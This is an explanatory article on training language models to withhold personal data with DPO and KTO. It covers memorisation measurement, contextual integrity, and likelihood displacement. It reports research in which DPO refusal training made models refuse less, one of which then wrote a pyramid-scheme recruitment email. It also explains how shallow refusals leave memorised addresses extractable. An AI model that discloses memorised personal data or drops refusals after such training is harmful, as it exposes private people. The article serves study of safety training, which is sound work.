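# Training language models to withhold private information with DPO and KTO, and how that training can be lost

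## Private information in a language model's answers

Large language models learn from text that contains email addresses, phone numbers and other personally identifiable information (PII), meaning data that identify or locate a particular person, and they can reproduce some of it on request. Developers can train a model to refuse such requests. Two methods for doing this are direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of answers with one marked as better, and Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which uses single answers marked as desirable or undesirable. Both methods change the numbers inside the model that determine its answers. Any later training also changes these numbers, so the model may stop refusing.

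Suppose a company's language model has learned the email address of Marta Lindqvist, a piano teacher, from the web page of a choir she once ran. She complains, and the company trains the model to decline requests for the address, which it does in every test. Six months later, the company trains the same model on several thousand bookkeeping questions because it wants to sell the model to accountants. None of the new examples mentions Lindqvist, choirs or email, but the next day a user asks for her address and the model gives it. The address had stayed in the model throughout, and the bookkeeping training undid the refusal.

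### Tokens, weights and training

A language model works with tokens, pieces of text that are often shorter than a word. At each step it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole answer *y* to a prompt *x* is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on the prompt and on the tokens before it:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x) \cdot \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \cdots \pi_\theta(y_n \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{n-1})$$

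Here θ stands for the weights, the numbers (billions of them in current models) that training adjusts. Suppose that Lindqvist's address takes eight tokens and that each has a probability of 0.9. The full address then has a probability of about 0.43. If training makes the model far more likely to begin with an apology, the first token's probability might fall to 0.001 without changing the other seven. The probability of the full address then drops to about 0.0005, but anyone who supplies the first token will still get the rest nearly half the time. Real refusal training need not be this shallow, but the example shows why a refusal is not enough to tell whether the weights still hold the information.

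After pretraining, the long first stage of training on a general corpus, developers usually use supervised fine-tuning, in which they collect prompts with good answers and adjust the model's weights to make those answers more probable. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Algorithms for Differentially Private Language Model Alignment*, write the loss, which training minimizes, as the average of −log π<sub>θ</sub>(y⁺ | x), where π<sub>θ</sub>(y⁺ | x) is the probability the model assigns to the good answer y⁺ given the prompt x. For a request for private information, the good answer would be a polite refusal, and the loss includes no example of the answer to avoid.

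Adjusting every weight takes a lot of memory and computation, so many developers use low-rank adapters (LoRA). They freeze each original weight matrix W and train two thin matrices, B and A, so that the model uses W + BA in place of W. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank-8 adapter has 65,536 trainable numbers instead of about 16.8 million. A developer can keep the adapter as a separate file or merge it into W permanently.

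Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from comparisons. People see two answers to the same prompt and choose one, and their choices train a second model, the reward model, to give the preferred answer a higher score. Training then shifts the language model towards answers that score well. Pushed too far, this can wreck the model's general behaviour, so developers keep a frozen copy, the reference model, and charge a penalty for moving away from it. Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, give the standard objective:

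$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The first term is the expected reward. The second is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference model, averaged over the trained model's answers. It is zero when the two models agree, and the constant β sets how heavily this penalty counts. In privacy training, the reference model often still gives the address, so the penalty partly opposes the change the developer wants. DPO keeps the reference model but does not use a separate reward model.

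### Two kinds of disclosure

Lindqvist's address came from the model's weights, so the answer was a memorised disclosure, meaning one that reveals private data from training. A contextual disclosure passes on private data from the prompt, files, tools or stored memory to someone who should not receive it. The two are easy to confuse in a test. In *Beyond Single-Turn Privacy*, Khaderi, Makhlouf and Zhioua (2026) tried to extract Enron employees' contact details from chatbots whose underlying models had trained on the company's emails. Their main attack opened with a fragment of a real email header, which contained 3.9 genuine addresses on average. They therefore counted an address as leaked from training only if it was absent from everything the model received at that turn. This rule excluded between 29 and 53 percent of the raw matches.

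The instruction "never give this address" is coherent for memorised data, but it makes little sense for an assistant that reads someone's mail and has to pass on some of the contents. Much of the research on contextual disclosure takes its standard from contextual integrity, a theory the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed in 2004. The theory defines privacy as the appropriate flow of information, and holds that each social context has its own norms for what may flow to whom. *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025) lists the five parameters of such a norm: the subject of the data, the sender, the recipient, the type of data, and the transmission principle, which is the condition on the transfer (such as "with consent" or "with notice").

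An assistant that manages a user's messages should give her home address to a courier who asks for it to deliver a parcel, but not to a stranger who asks for it after replying to her advertisement for a second-hand metronome. The subject, sender and type of data are the same in both exchanges. The recipient differs, and so does the condition for sharing the address, because she ordered the parcel and expects a delivery. *Capable but Careless* (2026) describes a privacy violation as a breach of the norm for sharing information, so transmitting sensitive text is not in itself a violation.

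Current models are inconsistent about when they share private information. Ebead, Formanek and Leibo (2026), in *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity*, simulated conversations in which one language model held private information and another sought it. The holders shared it with rightful recipients when the need arose, but they also disclosed it to people who weren't entitled to it. *IDP-Bench* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark, PrivacyLens, in which leading models of 2024 leaked private information in over 25 percent of interactions. A model that refused every request would leak nothing, but it would also refuse people entitled to the information, so a training set for contextual disclosure needs examples of both sharing and withholding.

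### What refusal training acts on

Lindqvist's company could instead have removed her address from the training text before training began. Subramani, Ghate and Diab argue for this approach in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (2026), though their work shows that it is a large job. They estimate that the Pile, a public training corpus, contains about 12.6 million email addresses, and only about 30 percent of the strings their detectors flag as phone numbers are phone numbers. Cleaning the text also doesn't help with an existing model unless it is retrained.

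Unlearning, like refusal training, changes the weights of a finished model, but it has the more ambitious aim of removing the chosen data from the model rather than changing only its answers. An output filter leaves the weights alone and checks the text after the model has produced it. A filter has the advantage that the bookkeeping update would not have affected it, but one that looks for exact strings is easy to get around. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) describes 2022 work by Ippolito and colleagues in which a filter blocked every verbatim match, but slightly altered prompts that asked for a change of style still drew out memorised text. Gatekeeper models are a more flexible version of the same idea, and *Safer Reasoning Traces* (2026) applies them to the intermediate reasoning that some models write before an answer. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) also favours enforcement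 outside the model. It accepts that training a model to reason about contextual norms reduces inappropriate disclosure, but objects that the model still makes the decision.

Differentially private DPO addresses a different problem, the privacy of the alignment data. Differential privacy limits how much any one training record can affect the result. The version by Jiang and colleagues protects an annotator's choice between two answers, which might reveal a political opinion or a medical interest. It guarantees that swapping the preferred and the rejected answer in a training example changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e<sup>ε</sup>, where a small ε means strong protection. It treats the texts themselves as public. Chen and colleagues extend the protection to whole records in the alignment data, but neither method covers what a model learned in pretraining, so a model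 trained with either could still recite Lindqvist's address.

### Measuring disclosure

The strictest common measure of leakage is exact match. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, count a match when the true address or number appears as an unbroken string in the model's output under greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. Because exact match misses partial leaks, Subramani and colleagues add a graded score. They divide the number of character edits needed to reach the true string by that string's length, then subtract the result from one. They note that even the ending of an email address can reveal the country where someone lives.

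Greedy decoding yields one answer per prompt, but deployed models usually sample from the probabilities, and users can ask again. Recall@k accounts for this by measuring the share of test records for which the true value appears in at least one of k answers. If each independent attempt produces an address with probability p, the chance of seeing it at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>. A model that withholds the address 99 times in 100 (p = 0.01) therefore has a 63 percent chance of revealing it within a hundred attempts.

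The refusal rate is the share of requests that the model declines, and the leakage rate is the share whose answers contain the private information. The two need not add up to one, because a model may give a wrong address, which is neither a refusal nor a leak, or apologise and then disclose the real address, which can count as both. A refusal rate also means little without the refusal rate for harmless requests, such as asking for a public library's opening hours.

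None of these measures separates recall from a lucky guess, and for that researchers need decoys: invented people with invented addresses, in the same format as the real records, that never appeared in training. If a model "recovers" decoys as often as real records, it is guessing. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, turn the comparison into a formal test. They score the real record and N matched unseen ones by how probable the model makes each, and compute

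$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \text{number of unseen records that score at least as high}}{N+1}$$

A small value is evidence that the model memorized the record. With 99 decoys, the smallest possible value is 0.01, so a stricter test needs more decoys. A large value is inconclusive, because the model may have memorized the record in a form that this prompt does not elicit.

Correcting for false positives can substantially lower the measured rate of memorization. Cooper and colleagues took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B, an open model, and 5,000 from articles dated after its training ended. Given the preceding text, the model reproduced the next 10 tokens exactly for 7.54 percent of the training passages. The false-positive rate, estimated from the unseen passages, was 1.84 percent, or about 24 percent of the rate for the training passages. For 50-token continuations,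 the two rates were 0.74 percent and 0.04 percent. Email addresses are short, so they are closer to the 10-token case.

### Memory or pattern completion

Researchers disagree about how much of the leakage reported in the literature comes from memory. In 2022, *Are Large Pre-Trained Language Models Leaking Your Personal Information?* tested whether models would produce an email address when given either the text that preceded it in the training corpus or only the owner's name. Both kinds of prompt can contain clues to the address. Lindqvist's real address doesn't include any part of her name, but if it had been marta.lindqvist@example.org, a model that had not been trained on it might have produced it from her name.

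Luo and colleagues measure such clues with a cue score, which is the length of the longest string shared by the prompt and the target, divided by the length of the target. For email addresses, they score the parts before and after the @ sign separately and take an average weighted by length. The invented alternative scores about 0.71 for the prompt "The email of Marta Lindqvist is". They tested three multilingual models of up to 13 billion parameters in 32 languages. Prompted with the 100 tokens before each item, the largest model reproduced 1.08 percent of email addresses and 0.23 percent of phone numbers. The average cue score was 0.90 for the addresses it got right and 0.50 for those it missed, compared with 0.85 and 0.18 for phone numbers. For prompts scoring below 0.5, the hit rate for addresses fell close to zero. When the prompt gave a name instead of the original text, hits were even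 rarer, and roughly 80 percent of them were Gmail addresses, mostly in familiar forms such as first name and surname.

The most persuasive evidence from Luo and colleagues is a control in which they ran the same procedure on 16,826 samples from outside the training data. At every level of cue, the hit rates were nearly the same as for training samples. They also repeated the analysis on GPT-J-6B and the Enron emails, a standard pairing in earlier privacy work, and again found higher cue scores among the hits. They presented the work at the July 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), concluding that cues explain previously reported leakage better than memory does.

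Subramani and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from similar evidence. They checked 483 items of personal information from the Pile by hand and gave Pythia models up to 80 tokens of the text preceding each item. The 6.9-billion-parameter model completed 13.6 percent of the items exactly, compared with 2.7 percent for the smallest model. It completed nearly 20 percent of the email addresses and 14 percent of the IP addresses. They conclude that memorisation is rampant. But every item came from the training data, so there is no completion rate for unseen items from which to estimate how many were guessed, and larger models would be better at guessing as well as at remembering.

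Luo and colleagues are more convincing about what these match counts prove, but their broader conclusion, that PII memorisation is rare in practice, goes further than their method allows. An address that contains its owner's name can be both guessable and memorised, and a filter that discards all such addresses will miss the memorised ones. Their appendix also lists a few hits that cues hardly explain, including a Belarusian email address with a cue score of zero. They tested only pretrained models, not models fine-tuned on personal records.

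Experiments that plant the data avoid most of this difficulty. For *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models of 1 and 8 billion parameters on a corpus containing synthetic biographies. They inserted each biography a randomly chosen number of times between 0 and 256, and those left out serve as decoys. After 16 copies, an attacker who already had most of a person's details could infer a missing one from an 8-billion-parameter model with close to 100 percent accuracy, while an attacker with only the name did much worse. Under these conditions, models memorise personal details, and how much they disclose depends heavily on what the questioner already knows.

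Whether a model memorized a correct address or guessed it makes no difference to the person concerned, but it matters when testing refusal training. A refusal can suppress both, but unlearning cannot remove a stored record of a guess because none exists. When a real address reappears after an update, the tester needs to compare the match rate on decoys before and after the update, because an update that only made the model more likely to guess would raise that rate too.

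## How DPO turns pairs of answers into a refusal

To train a refusal with DPO, the company in Marta Lindqvist's case writes a preference pair, which consists of a prompt asking for her email address, a preferred answer that declines, and a rejected answer that gives the address. Supervised fine-tuning would use only the refusal. DPO uses both answers, and its loss falls when the refusal becomes more likely relative to the disclosure. Because only this relative probability matters, training can lower the loss while making the refusal itself less likely.

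### From a reward to a ratio of probabilities

Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a way to reach the goal of RLHF without training a reward model. Their derivation starts from the RLHF objective, the average reward minus the KL penalty. For a single prompt x and a model π, this is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} \right]$$

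Suppose for the moment that someone has supplied the reward. Dividing by −β turns the maximum into a minimum, and the reward can then move inside the logarithm:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\, \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}} \right]$$

The denominator is not a probability distribution, because its values over all possible answers need not add up to one. Let Z(x) be their sum. Dividing by it gives a proper distribution:

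$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The quantity to minimise is now the KL divergence between π and π\*, minus log Z(x). Z(x) does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise, so the best model is π\*. Each answer's probability under π\* is its reference probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. With β at 0.1, one extra point of reward raises an answer's probability relative to the others by a factor of e<sup>10</sup>, or about 22,000. With β at 1, the factor is about 2.7.

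Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, since it sums over every possible answer. Rafailov and colleagues get around this by solving the equation for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

An answer's reward is now β times the log of its probability under the optimal model divided by its probability under the reference model, plus a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt.

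The link to human choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which converts the rewards of two answers into the probability that a person prefers y⁺ to y⁻:

$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5. Only the difference between the rewards matters, so the term containing Z(x) cancels. What remains is to replace π\* with π<sub>θ</sub>, the model in training, and to take the negative logarithm of the probability of the recorded preference:

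$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The expectation is an average over the preference pairs, and the logarithms are natural. In practice, the reference model is the supervised fine-tuned model from which training starts (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*). The reference model's probabilities for the two answers never change, so a developer can compute them once.

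### The gradient

Training lowers the loss by moving the weights a small step against its gradient. Write r̂(y) for β log(π<sub>θ</sub>(y | x)/π<sub>ref</sub>(y | x)), the reward that the current model implies for an answer. The gradient is then

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\,\sigma\big(\hat r(y^-) - \hat r(y^+)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

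The last bracket pushes the model towards the refusal and away from the disclosure. The σ factor in front is the probability, under the implied rewards, that the disclosure is preferred to the refusal. It starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the model comes to favour the refusal, so pairs that the model already orders well have less influence on later steps.

Training toward the refusal and away from the disclosure changes the same weights. A step that makes the disclosure less likely can also make the refusal less likely, and nothing in the formula prevents this.

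### A worked example

Suppose the reference model gives the refusal a probability of 0.02 and the disclosure a probability of 0.60, and β is 0.1. Complete answers usually have much lower probabilities, but the arithmetic is the same. Before training, π<sub>θ</sub> equals π<sub>ref</sub>, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is −log σ(0) = −log 0.5 = 0.693.

After training, the refusal has a probability of 0.90 and the disclosure 0.001. The log-ratio is log(0.90/0.02) = 3.81 for the refusal and log(0.001/0.60) = −6.40 for the disclosure. The difference is 10.20, and multiplying it by β gives 1.02. Since σ(1.02) is 0.735, the loss is −log 0.735, or about 0.308.

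In the RLHF objective, the constant β sets the penalty for moving away from the reference model. It has a related role in the DPO loss, where it determines how far the model has to move for a given reduction in loss. With β at 0.5, the same change in probabilities would give a loss of 0.006, and the σ factor in the gradient would have fallen from 0.5 to 0.006, so the pair would have almost no further effect on training. With β at 0.1, the factor is still 0.265, so training continues to widen the gap.

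A low β suits a developer whose reference model still gives out the address, because the trained model needs to move away from that behaviour. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for a summarisation task, and tried values from 0.05 to 5 in one comparison. No value of β limits the total change. If every label favours the refusal, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, and training stops only when the developer ends it or the steps become negligible.

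### The same loss without the refusal

The loss depends on the trained model's probabilities for the two answers only through their ratio. In the example, the refusal ends up 900 times as probable as the disclosure. A model that gives the refusal a probability of 0.01 and the disclosure 0.0000111 has the same ratio and so the same loss.

| Model | Refusal | Disclosure | All other answers | Loss |
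|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.693 |
| Trained, intended result | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.099 | 0.308 |
| Trained, displaced result | 0.01 | 0.0000111 | 0.99 | 0.308 |

In the displaced result, the refusal is half as probable as before training, and almost 99 percent of the probability is on answers outside the pair. Some of those answers may be other refusals, but others may disclose the same information in different words. For example, if the rejected answer began "Her email address is", the model might instead write "You can reach her at" followed by the address.

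The KL penalty in the original objective does not rule this out. Each of the two trained models is optimal for some reward function, and both functions place the refusal 1.02 points above the disclosure. The functions differ in the rewards they give all the other answers, and a single comparison gives no information about those rewards. During RLHF, a separate reward model would at least score a reworded disclosure if the language model produced one, although the score might be wrong. Ordinary DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs and does not sample new answers, so it never evaluates a reworded disclosure that is not in those pairs.

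In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call the effect likelihood displacement. They define it as a fall in the average log-probability of the preferred answers while training reduces the loss. They call it benign if the probability goes to answers as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones. Several groups had already noticed preferred answers losing probability under DPO and attributed this to limited model capacity, interference between training examples, or the supervised stage before DPO.

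Razin and colleagues tested those explanations in a simpler setting. They trained each model for 100 steps of DPO on one prompt, which asked whether it agreed with a statement, and one pair of single-token answers. The preferred token still lost probability. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 on average, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but it moved to other spellings of "yes". The preferred token also lost probability in models that had skipped the supervised stage.

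These figures are the largest fall between any two steps, though, not the change from start to finish. The paper's appendix shows that some runs ended with milder results. In the OLMo-1B runs, the probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.40 on average after five steps, but by step 25 variants of "no" had gained the most. When Llama-3-8B learned to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" was 0.86 higher after 100 steps than at the start, despite a large dip on the way. The single-token experiments show that a shift to the opposite meaning can happen even in a very simple setting. They are weaker evidence that the shift lasts, though a developer who ends training early might do so while it is present.

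### Why similar answers cause it

A language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, called the hidden vector, and has another vector for each token in its vocabulary. A token's score is the inner product of the two vectors, and higher scores mean higher probabilities. Suppose a toy model uses vectors with two coordinates, and the token vectors are (1, 0) for "Yes", (−1, 1) for "No" and (−2, 0) for "Never". To favour "No" over "Never", training moves the hidden vector in the direction of the difference between their token vectors, which is (1, 1). Adding this difference to the hidden vector raises the score of "Yes" by 1, leaves "No" unchanged and lowers "Never" by 2. The score of "No" rises relative to "Never", as intended, but the score of "Yes" rises relative to both. If "Yes" was more than twice as probable as "Never" at the start, "No" begins to lose probability as the hidden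 vector moves.

Training also adjusts the token vectors, which helps the preferred token. Razin and colleagues derive the balance of these effects for single-token answers. They prove that the preferred token's log-probability is pushed down more strongly the more its vector aligns with the rejected token's vector, and the more the vectors of other likely tokens align with the difference between those two vectors. For longer answers, the similarity of the hidden vectors also matters. Extra training pairs can make the fall worse, so the earlier explanation about interference is partly right.

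The proofs simplify training by assuming that it can adjust each hidden vector freely, whereas in a real model the vectors all come from shared weights. They also describe only the direction of change at one instant, under infinitely small steps. They do settle a dispute about the "squeezing effect" proposed by Yi Ren and Danica Sutherland, in which pushing down an unlikely answer mostly benefits answers that are already likely. Razin and colleagues prove that in the setting Ren and Sutherland analysed, where the hidden vector stays fixed, the preferred token never loses probability, because the push towards it outweighs the squeeze. The movement of the hidden vectors is therefore essential to explaining why the preferred token can lose probability.

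From the theory they derive a score for finding troublesome pairs in advance, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES). Let H⁺ be the sum of the hidden vectors from which the model predicts each token of the preferred answer, and H⁻ the corresponding sum for the rejected answer. Then

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle H^+, H^- \rangle - \lVert H^+ \rVert^2$$

A higher score means that the model represents the two answers more similarly. The formula sets many coefficients in the theorem to one, although only about 69 percent of them were positive in real models, so its usefulness depends on how well it predicts. To test it, Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in a standard preference dataset by CHES, took groups of 512 from five points in the ranking, and trained a separate model on each group. The higher a group's score, the further the probability of its preferred answers fell, though in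 the lowest-scoring group it rose. Edit distance, which counts the character or token changes between two texts, did not predict the outcome, although earlier work had suggested it as a warning sign.

### Refusal training that reduced refusals

Razin and colleagues then used DPO to train models to refuse harmful requests, rather than requests for private information. They took 435 unsafe prompts from the SORRY-Bench benchmark and used 85 percent of them for training. Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct each wrote two answers per prompt, and a judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not. Refusals counted as better. If both answers were refusals, or neither was, a reward model chose between them.

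Both models already refused most of the prompts, so in over 70 percent of the pairs the preferred and rejected answers were both refusals. After training, Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts dropped from 80.5 to 54.8 percent and Llama's from 74.4 to 33.4 percent, with similar drops on the held-out prompts. For example, when asked for an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme, Llama initially gave two almost identical refusals, one of which was labeled as preferred, but after DPO it wrote the email.

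IPO, another loss for preference pairs, did not solve the problem. The researchers also tried three remedies with DPO. The first added a supervised fine-tuning (SFT) term to the loss, which directly rewards a high probability for the preferred answer. The second replaced the models' own answers with "gold" pairs, each made of one refusal and one non-refusal that people had labelled. The third kept only the 5 percent of pairs (roughly 18 of 370) with the lowest CHES scores, after correcting the scores for length because long rejected answers otherwise tend to score high.

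| Training | Change in log-probability of preferred answers, Gemma | Same, Llama | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, original pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell sharply |
| DPO with SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 | Did not fall |
| DPO, gold pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | Did not fall |
| DPO, filtered pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose more than with the SFT term |

In the filtered runs, the models refused more often even though the preferred refusals still lost a great deal of probability. That probability likely went to refusals worded differently, which would make the displacement benign. The filter thus prevented the harmful result without preventing displacement. A developer who monitored only the probability of the preferred refusals would have rejected these models, even though their behaviour had improved.

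The SFT term gives the two trained models in the worked example different losses. It adds −λ log π<sub>θ</sub>(y⁺ | x) to the loss, where λ sets its weight. With λ at 0.1, the value Razin and colleagues chose for Llama, the total loss is about 0.32 for the intended result and about 0.77 for the displaced result, so training favors the model that keeps the refusal probable. The term still applies to only one wording of the refusal, which may be why filtering raised refusal rates further.

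The gold pairs are the most encouraging result for private information, because a refusal and an actual disclosure also differ clearly. The risk is greater when a company repeats the process on a model that already declines most requests. If it samples two answers to "What is Marta Lindqvist's email address?" and gets two refusals, it should discard the pair instead of choosing the more courteous one. Two disclosures also make a poor pair, since training on only the non-refusal pairs lowered refusal rates too in the SORRY-Bench experiment. A disclosure and a copy of it with the address blanked out might be a poor pair as well, because the two answers share nearly all their text, although Razin and colleagues did not test such pairs.

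Their evidence on refusals comes from two models, with 2 and 8 billion parameters, and one set of prompts, and they do not claim that the collapse is universal. Many developers have used DPO successfully, so the result is best read as a warning about a particular kind of training data.

### Later work on displacement

Later research has found the effect in other settings and has mostly looked for changes to the method. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) tracked the probabilities of answers outside the pair. When the model trained on a single pair, answers similar in meaning to the preferred one also became more likely. With many pairs, updates from one pair affected related answers in others. The paper calls this interference semantic spillover and proposes it as a possible cause of displacement. Spillover could help privacy, since a refusal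 about one person's address might carry over to requests for another's. It could also weaken privacy if the training set contains pairs that favour giving out similar-looking information.

*Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) draws on earlier analysis that found DPO depends strongly on its supervised starting point and tends to prioritise lowering the probability of rejected answers. In the worked example, whether DPO favours raising the refusal or lowering the disclosure depends on their current probabilities. The refusal starts out less probable, so a small absolute change in its probability affects the loss 30 times as much as the same change for the disclosure, which favours raising the refusal. Once the refusal reaches 0.90 and the disclosure 0.001, a change in the disclosure's probability has 900 times the effect, and lowering it further takes priority. The paper proposes a bilevel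 method as a remedy, placing one optimisation problem inside another.

Displacement also occurs in models that process images and video. *LeanPO* (2025) argues that the repetition between video frames amplifies it, and *ACPO* (2026) counters it in vision-language models by constraining the two answers in a pair differently. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers on DPO's tendency to drive the probabilities of both answers towards zero. It revisits DPO's derivation to look for replacements for the KL divergence that would keep the method solvable and stable.

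*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (September 2026) still describes displacement as a critical issue for DPO and its relatives. Like Razin and colleagues, it identifies pairs of similar answers as a source of trouble. Its method keeps these pairs but uses them as weak evidence about which direction is better, rather than putting them directly into the loss. For a company that can write its own refusals, choosing pairs with clearly different answers is simpler. The newer methods matter more when the data come from people comparing two plausible answers, because the similar pairs may then hold most of the information.

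### What a low loss leaves open

Even when displacement does not occur, a low loss reflects only the probabilities of the training answers to the training prompts. If all the training prompts are English requests for Lindqvist's address, the loss does not measure whether the model also refuses in Swedish or refuses to give her phone number. Neural networks often generalise beyond their training examples, and a developer may reasonably hope for that here, but it depends on how the network represents language and has to be tested separately.

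The model also doesn't have to recognise private data. The loss uses a label for which answer is preferred, but has no variable for whether an answer identifies someone. A model could reach an equally low loss by refusing every question that contains the name Lindqvist, or every question about email addresses, including one about a town hall's public contact address. Training pairs in which the preferred answer helps with a harmless request would penalise these shortcuts, but only for the kinds of request the pairs cover.

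DPO can fail to suppress a reworded disclosure for a related reason. The analysis by Razin and colleagues implies that sharing opening words with the rejected answer further lowers an answer's probability, while sharing them with the preferred answer generally raises it. An answer that begins "I'm sorry" and then gives the address would share its opening with the refusal. Whether its probability rises overall depends on the rest of the answer, but developers should test for such disclosures.

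The loss can also fall while the fact remains in the model's weights. Training could lower the disclosure's probability to 0.001 by making only its first token improbable, as in the earlier eight-token example. The loss for the pair would then be the same as if training had erased the address from the weights.

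## KTO, NPO and other preference losses

DPO needs two answers to every prompt, which a company may not have. Its logs might hold a few hundred answers that users flagged for giving out someone's contact details, and many thousands that nobody flagged. KTO can train on both groups without pairing them, because each answer needs only a label, desirable or undesirable. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) uses only the answers the model should stop giving.

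### Single answers and a reference point

KTO is named after Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people value uncertain gains and losses. People judge an outcome by its distance from a reference point, care less about each further dollar, and feel a loss more than a gain of the same size. In the version Tversky and Kahneman fitted to experiments in 1992, the median person values a gain of z dollars at z<sup>0.88</sup> and a loss of z dollars at −2.25 z<sup>0.88</sup>. Winning $100 then has a value of about 58, and losing $100 about −129.

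Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, carried this idea over to language models. Their "outcome" is the log-ratio r = log(π<sub>θ</sub>(y | x)/π<sub>ref</sub>(y | x)), familiar from DPO. Their reference point z₀ is the KL divergence of the trained model from the reference model. They replaced the power function, which makes training numerically unstable, with the function σ, which also flattens out in both directions. *SLIME* (2026) writes the resulting loss for a single answer as two cases:

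$$\ell_{\mathrm{KTO}}(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\big(1-\sigma(\beta(r - z_0))\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable}\\[2pt] \lambda_U\,\sigma(\beta(r - z_0)) & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable} \end{cases}$$

The weights λ<sub>D</sub> and λ<sub>U</sub> set how much desirable and undesirable answers count, respectively. Both are 1 by default, so standard KTO has no loss aversion.

In the worked example for DPO, the trained model had log-ratios of 3.807 for the refusal and −6.397 for the disclosure. If β is 0.1, both weights are 1 and the reference point has reached 2, the refusal's loss is 1 − σ(0.1 × 1.807), or about 0.455, and the disclosure's loss is σ(0.1 × −8.397), or about 0.302. Before training, both log-ratios and the reference point were zero, so both losses were 0.5.

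The refusal's loss has hardly moved, because the reference point z₀ cancels more than half of its gain. Ethayarajh and colleagues intend this. If a model makes desirable answers more likely through a blunt change that also affects everything else it writes, the KL divergence rises too and the loss stays the same. But training treats z₀ as a constant when computing the gradient, so z₀ affects only the size of each step. Each step always makes a desirable answer more likely or an undesirable one less likely, and nothing in the loss pulls the model back.

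Computing z₀ exactly would require sampling many answers from the model at every step. KTO instead pairs each prompt in a small batch with the answer to a different prompt, averages the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs, and replaces a negative average with zero. This estimate may be less reliable on refusal data. A stock refusal such as "I can't share personal contact details" fits nearly any request for an address, so its log-ratio will rise as the model learns to refuse, even when it is paired with a different prompt. The estimate could therefore rise in batches with many such refusals and fall to zero in batches with many disclosures.

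For unbalanced data, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing the weights so that λ<sub>D</sub>n<sub>D</sub> is between 1 and 1.5 times λ<sub>U</sub>n<sub>U</sub>, where n<sub>D</sub> and n<sub>U</sub> are the numbers of desirable and undesirable answers. A company with 10,000 desirable answers and 1,000 disclosures would keep λ<sub>D</sub> at 1 and set λ<sub>U</sub> between about 6.7 and 10. They found this range by experiment on general benchmarks, and suggest making λ<sub>U</sub>n<sub>U</sub> the larger product where avoiding bad outputs matters most, as with toxicity. Privacy seems to me an equally good example, so the company would set λ<sub>U</sub> above 10.

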